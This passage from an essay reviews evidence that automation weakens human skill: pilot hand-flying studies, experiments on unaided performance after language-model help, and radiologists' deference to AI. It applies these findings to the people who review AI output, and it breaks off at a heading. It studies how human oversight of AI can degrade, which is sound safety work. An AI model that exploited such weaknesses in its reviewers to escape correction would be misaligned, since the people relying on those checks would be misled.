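Researchers who measured hand-flying in more detail did find signs that it deteriorates. *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners* (Ebbatson, 2009) tested 66 Boeing 737 pilots at a British low-fare airline. Each pilot approached a runway in cloud and a crosswind, with one engine shut down and no autopilot, flight director or autothrottle, and then had to abandon the landing. An examiner rated 78 per cent of the pilots as meeting the airline's desired standard and 22 per cent as tolerable but notably weaker. A second examiner independently rated 16 of the flights and agreed on 15. Every pilot had just passed the annual licence check, so the check had not distinguished good pilots from those who were only just acceptable.

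Total flying hours had no detectable relationship with performance. Pilots who had flown more approaches by hand in the previous month held their airspeed more steadily, with a correlation of 0.44. Ebbatson concluded that recent practice matters more than experience built up over a career.

The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks. Ebbatson compared practice with dozens of measures of performance and reported 12 significant correlations for recent practice and 6 for career hours on less automated aircraft. Judging by the published probabilities, Ebbatson appears to have used a one-sided test for recent practice and a stricter two-sided test for career hours. Only five of the 12 correlations pass the stricter test, though the one with airspeed is among them. Pilots also choose how often to fly by hand, and those who are good at it may do it more.

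For *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 2014), a large European airline rostered 57 of its pilots rather than relying on volunteers, and chose all but two at random. The 27 long-haul captains averaged 15,020 career flying hours but only 3.4 landings in the previous 30 days. The 30 short-haul first officers averaged 3,374 hours and 16.6 landings. After the researchers disabled the autopilot, seven captains and two first officers strayed beyond the limits that apply in licensing tests. Chance could just about explain that difference, but it could not explain why the captains' typical deviation from the ideal path was more than twice as large. Most of these captains would probably have satisfied the American rule of three take-offs and landings in 90 days.

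The captains were also 20 years older on average and flew an aircraft more than four times as heavy. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, partly addressed this problem by testing 126 randomly selected pilots in four groups, made up of captains and first officers from short-haul and long-haul fleets. Whether a pilot flew short-haul or long-haul was the best predictor of how accurately they hand-flew an approach. Recent practice was a significantly stronger predictor than time since flight school, total flying hours or hours on the aircraft type.

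This is the best evidence here that hand skills depend on recent practice. It is less clear how much automation contributes to the problem, because making few flights also limits long-haul pilots' practice. The finding is compatible with that of Casner and colleagues, who counted only errors large enough to matter in operation and still described the pilots' hand-flying as somewhat rusty.

Pilots' opinions of their own skill are an unreliable substitute for a test. In the Flight Safety Foundation's *Diminishing Skills?*, 30 airline pilots believed they had kept a high degree of skill but flew all five basic manoeuvres below the standard for an airline licence. On a five-point scale where the standard was 4, they averaged 3.2 for take-offs and 2.4 for holding patterns, according to the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards Associated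 With Increased Use of Flight Deck Automation* (2016). In Ebbatson's sample, however, 77 per cent of pilots thought automation had worn down their skills.

### Why the difference matters for overseers

People who review text, code or scans have few manual skills to lose. Their work resembles the tasks that pilots found hard in Casner and colleagues' study, such as keeping track of a procedure, checking a suspicious reading against independent evidence and working out what has gone wrong. If cognitive skills do fade faster than manual ones, overseers need to practise them more regularly. They also get no routine practice like a pilot's hand-flown take-off unless their employer arranges it.

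The instrument faults are the closest parallel to an overseer's job. The pilots did not know that the alerting system was off, just as a software reviewer may not know that an automated checker has stopped covering part of the code. Nearly all the pilots noticed something odd, but fewer looked for independent evidence. A reviewer might likewise be surprised by a figure in an AI-written report but approve the report anyway because the rest looks sound. A test of unaided judgement should therefore record whether the reviewer notices something odd, checks the figure, identifies the error and stops the report.

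The two kinds of skill overlap somewhat, even in flying. Expert pilots told Ebbatson that they predict how the aircraft will respond and so need fewer corrections. Part of what looks like skill with the controls is therefore knowledge of how the aircraft behaves. An experienced code reviewer may similarly know where a certain kind of change tends to cause trouble and look there first.

### What the regulators did

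In January 2013, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US airlines, issued a safety alert titled *Manual Flight Operations*. The FAA reported that an analysis of normal flights, incidents and accidents had found an increase in manual handling errors. It warned that continuous use of automation could weaken pilots' ability to recover an aircraft quickly from a dangerous state, and encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when their workload was low.

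That September, a joint government and industry working group found weaknesses in pilots' manual flying and in their awareness of speed and altitude, and too much reliance on automation. According to the Inspector General, the group recommended that the FAA develop standards and guidance for training, checking and opportunities to practise. In November the FAA published a rule requiring new hand-flown exercises in simulators, including stall recovery and complete arrivals and departures. Airlines had until 2019 to comply.

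The Inspector General's audit, published three years after the alert, found that the FAA had not determined whether pilots were flying by hand more often. Senior FAA officials estimated that pilots used automation 90 per cent of the time, but no industry-wide analysis supported the figure. Of the nine airlines the auditors visited, only two analysed how much their pilots used the autopilot. Two of the nine discouraged hand-flying in normal conditions. One of these restricted it to "low-threat" environments, where its managers said their pilots rarely, if ever, flew.

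An FAA-authorised pilot examiner told the auditors that most pilots switch on the autopilot as soon as they can during an evaluation, to reduce the chance of an error. A pass obtained this way is poor evidence of unaided skill. A test of reviewers could have the same weakness if it allowed AI help but did not record when they used it.

Monitoring was even harder for the FAA to assess. Only 5 of the 19 simulator training plans the auditors reviewed specifically mentioned it, and FAA inspectors said they did not know how to judge it beyond listening for pilots' spoken reports to each other. Industry experts had suggested measuring whether pilots detect a changed autopilot setting or a deviation from the flight path, which is similar to planting errors for a reviewer to find. The Inspector General recommended that the FAA define such measures. The FAA agreed to describe monitoring duties but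 rejected using metrics as the basis for training.

The audit cites the crash of Asiana Airlines flight 214, which came down short of a runway in San Francisco in July 2013. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US air accidents, found that the crew had not properly understood the automation, had let the airspeed fall through poor monitoring and had failed to abandon the landing correctly. These findings link the accident to poor monitoring but do not establish that automation had eroded the crew's skill. Poor monitoring is also an old problem. The board found monitoring errors in 31 of 37 airline accidents that it reviewed from 1978 to 1990.

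### The advice since the audit

The FAA's *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017) encourages pilots to occasionally fly whole departures and arrivals by hand, and even entire flights where this is practicable and allowed. It advises airlines against quotas, such as ten hours of hand-flying a month, unless scientific evidence supports them. The studies described above do not provide that evidence. The simulator studies of working airline pilots tested each pilot only once, so they could not show how quickly skill fades or how much practice restores it. The 1971 experiment followed its pilots over time, but they did no flying for four months, so it cannot show how much practice is enough.

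Like the alerts, the FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) is guidance that airlines are free not to follow. It says more about cognitive skills than the alerts do, and reports that accidents and incidents show a pattern of manual flying errors in abnormal situations linked to deficient cognitive skills. It also warns that pilots know many of the standard hand-flown exercises so well that their results may not reflect their skill at anything else. The FAA recommends adding unexpected scenarios, such as a visual approach flown by hand from 20 miles out without the flight director, automatic thrust or guidance from air traffic control.

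A 2013 NASA study that the Inspector General summarises supports that recommendation. Pilots in the study faced abnormal events both in the scripted form common in airline training and in less predictable conditions. The responses they had learned in training did not necessarily carry over to realistic situations. Reviewers who always see the same kinds of planted error may likewise learn to pass the test without getting better at finding other errors.

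The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) updated its advice in June 2025. *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025) describes airline policies that range from requiring full automation except at take-off and landing to encouraging pilots to disconnect it whenever possible below a certain altitude. EASA encourages hand-flying but is more cautious than the FAA about practice on scheduled flights, and wants airlines to assess carefully when to allow it. Its recommendations are not mandatory either.

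These documents contain little evidence that the advice has changed what pilots do. In 2022 the FAA reported that pilots still flew by hand, on average, for only a small part of each flight, usually take-off and landing. EASA's bulletin, first issued in 2013, has no figures on whether hand-flying has increased or pilots' skills have improved since then. EASA does ask airlines to use recorded flight data to check whether hand-flying leads to more or larger deviations, and to adjust their policies accordingly.

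Such monitoring could discourage practice. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* reports that pilots avoid flying by hand partly because they fear their deviations will show up in the recorded data. An employer that records reviewers practicing without AI would have to keep the results out of disciplinary decisions, or reviewers would have the same reason to leave the AI on.

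### How far the comparison with pilots holds

Aviation gives good reason to expect that people's judgment will get worse if they stop practising. But as Gan and Gan note, none of the aviation evidence isolates how a change in practice affects later unaided performance, so it cannot show how quickly reviewers would lose skill. Reviewing also differs from flying in ways that affect both the risk of skill loss and how to test for it.

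Pilots' performance can be judged against clear standards. Haslbeck and colleagues could hold captains and first officers to the same licensing limits, and Casner and colleagues knew an altimeter was wrong because they had caused the error. By contrast, experts may disagree about whether a post counts as harassment or whether a model's answer gives dangerous help. Realistic tests of such work are fairly easy to build, since an old post or code change on a screen is much the same as a new one. Agreeing on the right answers is harder, and without that agreement a low score may reflect a difference of opinion.

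The pilot's task is also more stable. Navigating by radio beacon requires much the same skills as it did decades ago, but AI systems can change within months, and their errors change with them. If a reviewer scores lower this year than last, they may have lost skill, or the errors may have become subtler. Retesting the reviewer on last year's cases would help to separate these explanations, provided the reviewer did not remember the cases. But this would measure skill at catching errors that the current system may no longer make.

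Casner and colleagues found that hand skills last, but they add that pilots must first have mastered them. All 16 of their pilots had learned to fly and navigate without the automation. The aviation studies are therefore of little help with overseers who have used AI since their first day in the job and may never have acquired the skill.

In other respects, overseers are easier to keep in practice than pilots. The FAA struggled to find out how often pilots flew by hand, but a software company can record whether the AI was on during each review. Practice is also safer for overseers, because a moderator can use copies of posts that colleagues have already judged, so mistakes affect nobody, whereas a pilot hand-flying a scheduled flight has passengers aboard.

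## Do language models weaken the reasoning of people who use them?

People who have just used a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often do worse without it than people who never had it. Researchers have found this in randomised experiments on fractions, reading, programming and school mathematics, although a few experiments found no harm or even a benefit. Random assignment gave these experiments a comparable group that worked unaided, which the colonoscopy and pilot studies lacked. But most participants were students, online volunteers or people learning something new, and many used the AI for less than an hour. After so short a time, people who score low have probably learned less or tried less hard rather than lost a skill.

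### When the AI disappears

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with a total of 1,222 people in the United States. In the first, 354 people worked through 15 fraction arithmetic problems. One group had an assistant based on GPT-5 for the first 12 problems. The researchers had given it the solutions, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. They then removed the assistant without warning, and participants had to do the last three problems alone. The control group worked alone throughout. Anyone could skip a problem, and pay did not depend on getting answers right.

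The people who had used AI solved 57 per cent of the last three problems, against 74 per cent in the control group. They also skipped 20 per cent of these problems, against 11 per cent in the control group.

The exclusion rules probably inflated this gap. To keep only people who could do basic fractions, the researchers dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people in the AI group could pass this filter by copying answers. The filter and an attention check removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group and only 6 of the 191 in the AI group. The AI group therefore kept the kind of weak participants that the control group lost. In the extreme case where none of the excluded people could have solved any of the last three problems, both full groups would have averaged about 55 per cent and the gap would disappear.

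Liu and colleagues acknowledged this flaw and corrected it in their second experiment, with 667 people. Everyone first tried three easy problems alone, and the researchers excluded those who solved none. This rule and the attention check removed 41 people from each group. The control group also had a side panel of worked examples, which disappeared before the final problems, so both groups saw the screen change in the same way.

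In the second experiment, the AI group solved an average of 71 per cent of the three final problems and the control group 77 per cent. Chance alone would produce a difference this large about two times in 100. The gap is roughly a third the size of the one in the first experiment, and a rough calculation suggests the true figure could be anywhere from 1 to 12 percentage points. This is good evidence of a small drop in unaided performance. The AI group also skipped 10 per cent of the problems, compared with 7 per cent for the control group, but chance could easily explain that difference, so it is weak evidence that people give up more.

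The third experiment used reading comprehension, which is closer to what many overseers do. The 201 participants read pairs of short texts and chose how the author of one would respond to the other. They answered five questions with or without AI, then three more without it. The AI group got 76 per cent right and the control group 89 per cent. The AI group skipped 8 per cent and the control group 1 per cent, where any answer given in under five seconds counted as a skip.

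### Asking for answers and asking for help

After the second experiment, Liu and colleagues asked people in the AI group how they had used the assistant. Most had used it to get answers.

| Use of the AI | People | Final problems solved | Final problems skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly for answers | 189 | 65% | 13% |
| For hints or clarification | 82 | 76% | 5% |
| Not at all | 37 | 89% | 7% |
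| Control group | 277 | 77% | 7% |

People who asked for hints did about as well as the control group, while people who asked for answers did much worse. But participants chose for themselves how to use the AI, so asking for answers may not explain the difference. The 37 who ignored the AI worked alone, just like the control group, yet solved 12 percentage points more of the final problems. They were presumably better at fractions or more motivated to begin with, even though the three easy problems had not shown a difference. People who asked for hints may also have differed from those who asked for answers.

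A trial in high-school mathematics avoided this problem by assigning the kind of help at random. Bastani and colleagues published the results in 2025, and Fan (2026) summarises them in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*. About a thousand students practised with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, with a version that gave hints instead of solutions, or with no AI. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48 per cent but lowered scores on a later exam without AI by 17 per cent. The hint-giving version raised practice scores by 127 per cent, and the researchers detected no loss on the exam. The type of help clearly made a difference, although a small loss from the hint-giving version is still possible.

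*Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) reports that the students who used the ordinary chatbot did not realise they were doing worse. In their own experiment, Maier and colleagues tried to change how people used an AI without restricting it. The 704 participants did an exercise on fractions, then took an unaided test. Some of those with AI received feedback between problems on how much help they had requested and what this meant for their learning. The feedback roughly halved the odds that people would ask for a complete answer (odds ratio 0.47) and raised the odds of success on the test by about half (1.51). The researchers assigned the feedback at random, so the improvement cannot be explained by more capable people choosing to receive it. But the feedback may also have encouraged people to try harder on the test, so the improvement may not come entirely from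 asking for fewer answers.

Another group earned more points for solving problems with less help, but this incentive had no detectable effect on either outcome. Employers who want reviewers to think more for themselves may have more success showing them their own patterns of AI use than offering a bonus.

Board games provide similar but weaker evidence. Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, had people solve Connect Four and Othello puzzles with an assistant that had access to the best move, then solve related ones alone. People who explained their own thinking to the assistant tended to play better afterwards (a correlation of 0.36), and those who asked for the solution tended to play worse (−0.22). These players also chose their own approach, so the correlations don't establish causation.

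### Learning to find mistakes

An overseer has to recognise errors, which is a different skill from producing right answers. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports the experiment most directly relevant to this skill. Shen and Tamkin asked 52 software developers to write two short programs with Trio, a library of ready-made code that none of them had used before. Half had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the whole program on request. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on how Trio works, what pieces of code do and why faulty code fails.

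The developers with AI averaged 50 per cent on the quiz and those without it averaged 67 per cent, according to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. The paper reports a difference of 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. Either way the gap is large, about three-quarters of a standard deviation (a measure of how much individual scores vary). The developers with AI finished about two minutes faster on average, but that difference could be due to chance.

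The groups differed most on the debugging questions, which asked people to find and diagnose errors. Shen and Tamkin suggest that the group without AI got more practice at debugging because they had to fix more of their own mistakes. The typical developer in that group ran into three errors while programming, compared with one for the typical developer with AI. The groups differed least in reading code, which both had done. Shen and Tamkin had not planned this breakdown, and each group had only 26 people, so the result needs to be replicated. If it is, the skill that suffers most is the one reviewers of AI-written code rely on.

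How much the developers learned again varied with how they used the AI. Twelve relied on it to write or debug their code, and the three groups they fell into averaged between 24 and 39 per cent on the quiz. Another twelve asked it for explanations or asked only about concepts. Their groups averaged between 65 and 86 per cent, which was similar to or better than the average for developers without AI. Each group had only two to seven people, and the developers had chosen for themselves how to use the AI.

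Shen and Tamkin also had trouble keeping people from using AI. In their first pilot, 35 per cent of the people who were supposed to work without it used it anyway. In a second pilot, about a quarter still did after explicit warnings. For the main experiment, they changed recruitment platforms and checked screen recordings. Liu and colleagues asked their participants not to use other tools, but some may have ignored the request, so the exact size of the gaps they measured is less certain.

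The developers in Shen and Tamkin's experiment had to ask a chatbot for help, but developers now often use coding agents, which edit the code directly. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a variant of noughts and crosses as a web page. One group used an agent, and the other used a chatbot that supplied only short, generic snippets, so those students had to write or adapt the code themselves. Students with the agent produced more accurate programs but scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on questions about their own code. Being able to review every edit and read a summary of it did not give them the same understanding as writing the code.

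All the students then had to add features to their programs with only the limited chatbot. Those who had used the agent did little better than the others, despite starting from better code. This result matters for overseers who have to repair a system as well as judge it. Because both groups had some AI help, the experiment cannot show how either would have done without any.

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025), a month-long study of fake news, comes even closer to the work of a moderator. Participants saw news headlines with pictures, half of them real and half generated by AI. In each of three sessions, two weeks apart, they judged four items alone, discussed them with a chatbot that tried to persuade them of the right answer, and then judged new items alone. The analysis covers the 67 of 105 recruits who completed all three sessions and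 passed the attention checks.

The chatbot raised people's accuracy on the items they discussed with it by about 21 percentage points. But their accuracy on the new items that followed was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first. Nearly all of this decline came from a lower hit rate (the share of fake items they called fake), while the false-alarm rate (the share of real items they called fake) hardly changed. People therefore became worse at telling fake from real, not just more reluctant to call something fake.

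Trattner (2026) points out in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* that it is hard to blame the AI for this apparent deskilling, because the study had no group that made the same judgements for a month without AI. Participants may have got bored, or the later items may have been harder. Accuracy at the start of each session, before any AI use, fell by only 6.8 points over the month, which could be due to chance (95 per cent confidence interval from a fall of 15.3 to a rise of 1.7). Rani and colleagues infer that people partly recovered between sessions, and that at least some of the decline came from short-term dependence or tiredness, either of which would pass with a rest. It is safer to conclude that a month of correct advice did not teach people to spot fakes.

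### Scores earned with AI

An organisation that has no unaided scores might try to estimate them from assisted work. Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, tested how well this works with logic puzzles, in which 124 people put six objects in order using five clues. Everyone solved puzzles alone, then spent 20 minutes on puzzles for which some could ask a simulated AI for help, then solved more alone. Each request deducted a fraction of a point and revealed the position of one object, always correctly.

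Wu and colleagues scored people by how many objects they placed correctly per minute, and used scores from the middle phase to predict scores in the last phase. The predictions were 0.22 objects a minute too high for people who had used the AI and 0.15 too low for everyone else. The error for AI users is modest, about 6 per cent of the 3.42 objects a minute they managed, and unsurprising, since the AI had supplied part of their earlier answers. But it would lead a manager to overrate people who rely on AI compared with colleagues who don't.

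The experiment is less conclusive about whether AI slowed learning. From the first phase to the last, people without AI improved by 1.95 objects a minute and people with cheap help by 1.32. This difference passes only a lenient statistical test, which looks for an effect in one direction and accepts a 10 per cent risk of a false positive. The finding that people asked for more help when it was cheaper also passes only this lenient test. In the final phase, all the groups were about equally accurate, but people who had had cheap help took 112 seconds per puzzle, against 92 for those without AI. The evidence for this difference in speed is stronger.

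Wu and colleagues also conclude that independent effort mattered more than the number of requests for help. They measured effort as the share of time a person worked on a puzzle before first asking for help. People with a higher share improved more, but the estimate is barely distinguishable from zero (0.125, interval 0.002 to 0.246). The estimate for the number of requests was almost exactly zero (interval −0.122 to 0.124). These intervals are wide enough that the two could matter about equally. The conclusion is plausible and agrees with the experiments on answers and hints, but this experiment adds little evidence for it.

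### Experiments that found no harm

AI help does not always reduce what people can do alone. Trattner describes an experiment in which Karny and colleagues (2024) gave people AI help with a series of linked decisions. People did better while they had the help, and the researchers detected neither a loss of skill nor a lasting benefit once it was gone. Trattner also cites an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues (2025) in which people chose exercises for others with AI help. For some, the AI explained only its own choice, while for others it gave contrastive explanations, which compared one option with another. Those who got contrastive explanations did better when they later worked alone. The experiment compared two kinds of AI help, so it doesn't show that either was better than none.

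Fan describes a clearer benefit. Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave some of their 211 participants an AI assistant and then tested everyone under supervision without it. Those who had used the assistant scored 0.27 standard deviations higher, and most of the gain remained a week later. The gain was concentrated among people who had asked the assistant to explain concepts. Those who had used it to write text did not keep their gains once it was taken away. In a trial with 968 people by Kumar and colleagues (2026), participants practised responding with empathy while an AI judged their attempts and gave guidance. They improved by nearly one standard deviation on most measures.

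In both of these positive trials, the people who gained still did much of the thinking themselves. A reviewer who reaches a verdict and then compares it with the AI's is in a similar position to Kumar's participants, while one who reads the AI's verdict first has less thinking left to do. But none of these trials tested reviewers, and the AI in Kumar's trial was designed to teach, unlike most tools for checking AI output.

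### Less skill, less learning or less effort

A lower unaided score can mean that people lost a skill, never acquired it, or didn't try. An employer would offer regular practice to people who lost the skill, training to those who never learned it, and a stronger incentive to those who didn't try. Few experiments were designed to tell these causes apart.

To show a loss of skill, researchers have to test people before and after they use AI, and compare any drop in their scores with that of similar people who worked without it. Liu and colleagues did most of this in their second experiment. People who had asked the AI for answers solved 11 percentage points fewer of the final problems than of the easy ones at the start. But two of the three final problems were harder than those at the start, and people are unlikely to have forgotten how to do fractions in fifteen minutes. The study of fake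 news had repeated tests but no comparison group. None of these experiments therefore demonstrates deskilling in the strict sense.

Reduced learning explains most of the results better than lost skill does. Nobody in Shen and Tamkin's experiment knew Trio beforehand, so they had no skill in it to lose. In the logic puzzles, almost everyone improved, and people with cheap help probably improved less. Even in the fraction experiments, the control group had just solved 11 or 12 problems unaided, including one that was repeated among the final problems, so practice may explain part of their advantage. An overseer who learns the job with AI could fall behind in the same way. One longer-term trial of 120 people by Barcaui (2025), which Fan also reviews, also points this way. Those who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than the others on a surprise test 45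 days later.

Liu and colleagues argue that effort fell too, and their skip rates are the most direct evidence of this. They suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, so working alone feels harder than before. Skipped problems counted as wrong, so giving up lowered the scores. On attempted problems, the published averages imply that the AI group got 71 per cent right in the first experiment against 83 per cent for the control group, 79 against 83 in the second, and 83 against 90 in the third. Skipping therefore explains only part of the gap. People may also have put less thought into the problems they attempted, which skip rates don't measure.

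A diary study supports the idea that motivation suffers. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), students and other knowledge workers who temporarily stopped using language models reported less motivation to understand texts or improve their writing. Some put tasks off or avoided them. The participants knew they were supposed to go without the models, so their complaints may partly reflect annoyance at the study's rules.

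The table compares what four of the experiments can show.

| | Unaided test beforehand | Group without AI | Pay for right answers in the final test | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, second experiment | Yes, three easy problems | Yes | No | Less learning, less effort or both |
| Shen and Tamkin | No, but everyone was new to the library | Yes | No | Less learning |
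| Wu and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Less learning, on weak evidence |
| Rani and colleagues | Yes | No | No | Unclear |

Paying people for right answers helps rule out lack of effort as an explanation. Wu and colleagues did this, and the people who had had cheap help took longer over the final puzzles without becoming less accurate, so they don't seem to have given up. A better test would pay half the participants for right answers and the other half a flat fee. If the gap between AI users and the control group were smaller among those paid for right answers, effort would be part of the explanation. It would also help to measure separately how earlier AI use changes later performance and how removing the tool affects people immediately, as Trattner proposes.

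An employer who tests reviewers with nothing at stake would have the same difficulty interpreting the results. Reviewers who expect to have their AI back the next day may see little point in trying hard, so a low score could reflect low effort more than what they can do in an emergency.

### Experienced professionals

The developers in Shen and Tamkin's experiment were the most experienced people in any of these trials. More than half had been programming for at least seven years, according to the paper, although Anthropic calls them mostly junior. At every level of experience, those without AI scored higher on average, so experience did not obviously protect people who were learning something new. This matters for overseers because the systems they check change often, and even veteran reviewers regularly have to learn new material.

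But the experiment did not test skills that the developers already had. The evidence from 2026 on those skills comes mostly from surveys and observation. Margondai and colleagues reviewed field evidence on the loss of unaided skill and found little beyond the disputed Polish colonoscopy study, the example of aviation and a set of small or correlational findings. They also note that research on earlier technologies gives considerable reason to doubt that such losses are general.

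In a survey described in *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), developers said that with AI they less often stepped through code with a debugger, read documentation or reviewed colleagues' changes, and more often lost track of what their code was meant to do. They reported finding and fixing bugs about as much as before. If these reports are accurate, developers still debug but do less of the close reading that helps them understand a program, though a survey cannot show whether they have become worse at such reading.

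*Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a study of professional developers, links incomplete checking of AI-written code to a weaker grasp of that code. It also concludes that seniority does not reliably make people competent at working with AI. Working without AI is a different skill, but the finding is still a reason not to exempt senior staff from tests. The study found that shared team conventions can help developers understand code they did not write, which may partly make up for the practice they lose.

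Evidence from elite competitive programming suggests that any change may come mainly through newcomers. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) reports that newer competitors practise differently, in a way consistent with AI help, and that established competitors taking up AI do not explain the difference. The data cannot show that AI caused it. If it did, the concern would be more that newcomers never develop the skills (never-skilling) than that veterans lose them (deskilling).

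A software company could test its experienced reviewers more directly with a randomised trial like the one suggested for colonoscopy, switching off the AI for half of them for several months. All of them would be doing work they already knew, so if unaided scores fell more among those who kept the AI, the difference would be hard to explain as a failure to learn. The company would have to pay reviewers for good test results, or it could mistake a lack of effort for a loss of skill.

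## If the human and the AI do well together, why test the human alone?

A high joint score can come almost entirely from the AI. If reviewers and their AI together catch nearly all errors, an employer may see no problem, even while accepting that AI weakens people's unaided judgement, and may find out how much the score depended on the AI only when the AI fails.

### What a reviewer adds to a good checker

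Suppose an AI checker examines work that contains 100 errors and misses 10 of them. A reviewer then looks at everything the checker passed. If the reviewer independently catches 75 per cent of the missed errors, an average of 2.5 remain. If the reviewer catches 20 per cent, an average of 8 remain, and if the reviewer defers to the checker, all 10 remain.

| Reviewer | Errors left while the checker works | Errors left when the checker is down |
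|---|---|---|
| Catches 75 per cent | 2.5 | 25 |
| Catches 20 per cent | 8 | 80 |
| Defers to the checker | 10 | Unknown |

While the checker works, these teams catch 97.5, 92 and 90 per cent of errors, which all look respectable. The reviewers who catch 75 and 20 per cent of errors alone are then only 5.5 percentage points apart, but the gap is 55 points when the checker is down. The reviewer who defers might be better or worse alone than either of them, and the joint score doesn't show which.

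The calculation assumes that a reviewer is as good at catching the errors the checker missed as at catching any others. This is often false, because subtle errors tend to be hard for both people and machines. Suppose a reviewer working alone catches 75 of the 100 errors, including 72 of the 90 that the checker finds and 3 of the 10 that it misses. The reviewer's unaided hit rate is still 75 per cent, but the team now misses 7 errors instead of 2.5. If the reviewer's 75 included none of the 10, the reviewer would add nothing while the checker was working. To find out what its reviewers add, an organisation therefore has to score them separately on errors that the checker missed.

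### When unaided skill decides the outcome

Unaided skill matters most obviously when the checker is down but the work continues. As Gan and Gan point out, code can compile even when a scanner has failed to analyse it, so nothing forces a software team to stop.

A checker can also keep running on work unlike anything its developers validated it on. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports tests of Google's mammography AI on 115,973 past mammograms from the UK's National Health Service (NHS), then on 9,266 current cases at 12 sites, where the AI did not affect patients' care. Because the researchers were checking for problems, they found that the current cases differed enough from the past ones that they had to reset the threshold at which the AI flagged a scan. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes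 the radiologist Paola Clauser, who warns that a software update can change an AI's performance, and that even experienced radiologists who are used to a good AI may overlook the change. She recommends regularly testing the AI on a separate set of local cases. This detects drift more reliably than hoping that radiologists will notice it, but once a hospital has detected drift, its radiologists have to read scans without an AI they can trust.

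The person and the AI may also rely on the same wrong source. Gan and Gan give the example of a reviewer and a second model that use the same incorrect reference material. Switching off the AI would not help, because the reviewer would still look up the same wrong answer. Only someone who knew from another source that the reference was wrong would catch the error, so a test of unaided skill should include some cases in which the usual reference is wrong.

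### Experts who defer to the AI

Reviewers who have the skill to catch an error may still not use it when an AI has already given its verdict. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues demonstrated this bias in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). They asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, using the standard categories, and showed them suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

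| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the cases right when the suggestion was wrong. Sánchez cautions against applying these figures to ordinary practice, because the researchers only simulated an AI. The experiment also had no unaided readings, so it can't show how many of the 12 mammograms the radiologists would have misjudged without the suggestions.

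A newer experiment used a commercial AI and did include unaided readings. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) had ten NHS mammogram readers, with a median of 14 years' experience, examine 60 cases alone and then again with AI six weeks later. On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median hit rate fell from 71 per cent alone to 39 per cent with the AI. If these rates applied to the 10 errors that the checker missed in the example above, 6.1 would remain, rather than the 2.9 that a manager would expect from the unaided score.

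Deference may not explain the whole fall. On 14 normal scans that the AI wrongly flagged, the readers correctly cleared 39 per cent with the AI and 21 per cent alone. They were less inclined to call a scan suspicious in both groups of cases, perhaps because it was the second round. By a rough calculation, a general reluctance large enough to explain the improvement on normal scans would reduce the hit rate on the cancers the AI missed to about 51 per cent, not the observed 39. The study had no group that read the scans twice without AI, which would have shown whether the second round itself made readers more reluctant. The AI was also wrong in 28 of the 60 cases, far more often than in ordinary screening, and AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes the work as a pilot study.

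Doctors who consult a chatbot have a similar problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. Doctors given error-free recommendations scored 84.9 per cent on average, while those given recommendations with deliberate errors in three cases scored 73.3 per cent. The effect on those three cases was probably larger, since the average also includes the three cases with good advice.

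The trial had no group without AI, so it doesn't show that bad advice left doctors worse off than no advice. But in a study of 223 health professionals, summarised in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, wrong AI recommendations made participants significantly less accurate than they were unaided.

Some experts resist bad advice. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers judged brain scans with and without an AI that sometimes marked aneurysms that were not there. When the AI made these false findings, the inexperienced readers rated 23.3 per cent of the scans as clear, compared with 63.3 per cent without the AI. The very experienced readers rated 63.3 per cent as clear with or without it, although each group made only 30 such judgements. Taib's readers also coped well with false flags but badly with cancers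 the AI had not flagged. Experts may find it easier to dismiss something the AI has marked than to search thoroughly after it has found nothing.

Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that doctors deferred more to an AI when they saw its recommendation before forming their own view. An employer could therefore have reviewers record a verdict before they see the AI's, which would also produce a regular record of their unaided judgement.

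### How well people and AI do together

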